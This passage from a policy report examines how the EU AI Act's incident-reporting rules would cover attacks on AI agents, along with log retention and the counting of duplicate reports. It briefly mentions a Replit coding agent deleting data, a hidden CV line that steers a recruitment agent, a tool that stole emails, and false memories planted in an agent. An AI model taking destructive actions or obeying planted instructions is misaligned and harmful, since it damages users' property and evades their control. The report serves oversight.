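- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by existing EU product-safety laws. Authorities may receive few reports before those dates because the postponed chapter also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

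Many attacks on agents will remain outside Article 73 even after those dates, because the duty to report depends on harm, not on whether someone has compromised the system. EchoLeak caused no documented harm to a customer, so it would not qualify. The Replit deletion did cause damage, but it would probably be excluded because an ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk. A recruitment agent that approves a candidate because of a hidden line in a CV would be high-risk, but the wrong approval might not count as one of the four harms. Other laws might still require a report, for example if an attacker stole personal data.

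Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets out the details in its Commitment 9. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the code is the EU's most detailed instrument on incident reporting. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model doesn't have this duty, and the model provider might never learn of an attack like postmark-mcp, in which the tool itself stole the emails.

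The AI Act also requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't specifically require the logs to record tool calls, memory writes or delegation. If an attacker plants a false memory in January and the agent acts on it in September, the company may already have deleted the evidence of how the attack began.

Mandatory reports would still need cleaning before anyone could count them. Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete report and complete it later, and an incident in three countries could produce reports to three authorities. Counting every report as a separate incident can nearly double the total. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* collected 8,019 US data-breach filings for 2025, but these described only 4,080 different breaches. About half of the people affected were victims of a single attack, on the health-payments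 company Change Healthcare. The attack happened in February 2024, but the final notification came twenty months later.

National authorities must pass the reports they receive under Article 73 to the European Commission, which could merge duplicates and date each incident by when it happened. A common reporting form would make this easier, and the Commission published a draft in September 2025, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025). The number of reports will probably jump when the postponed rules take effect, as it did when air traffic controllers got their new reporting programme. So a growth rate would have to start from a later year, once providers were used to reporting.
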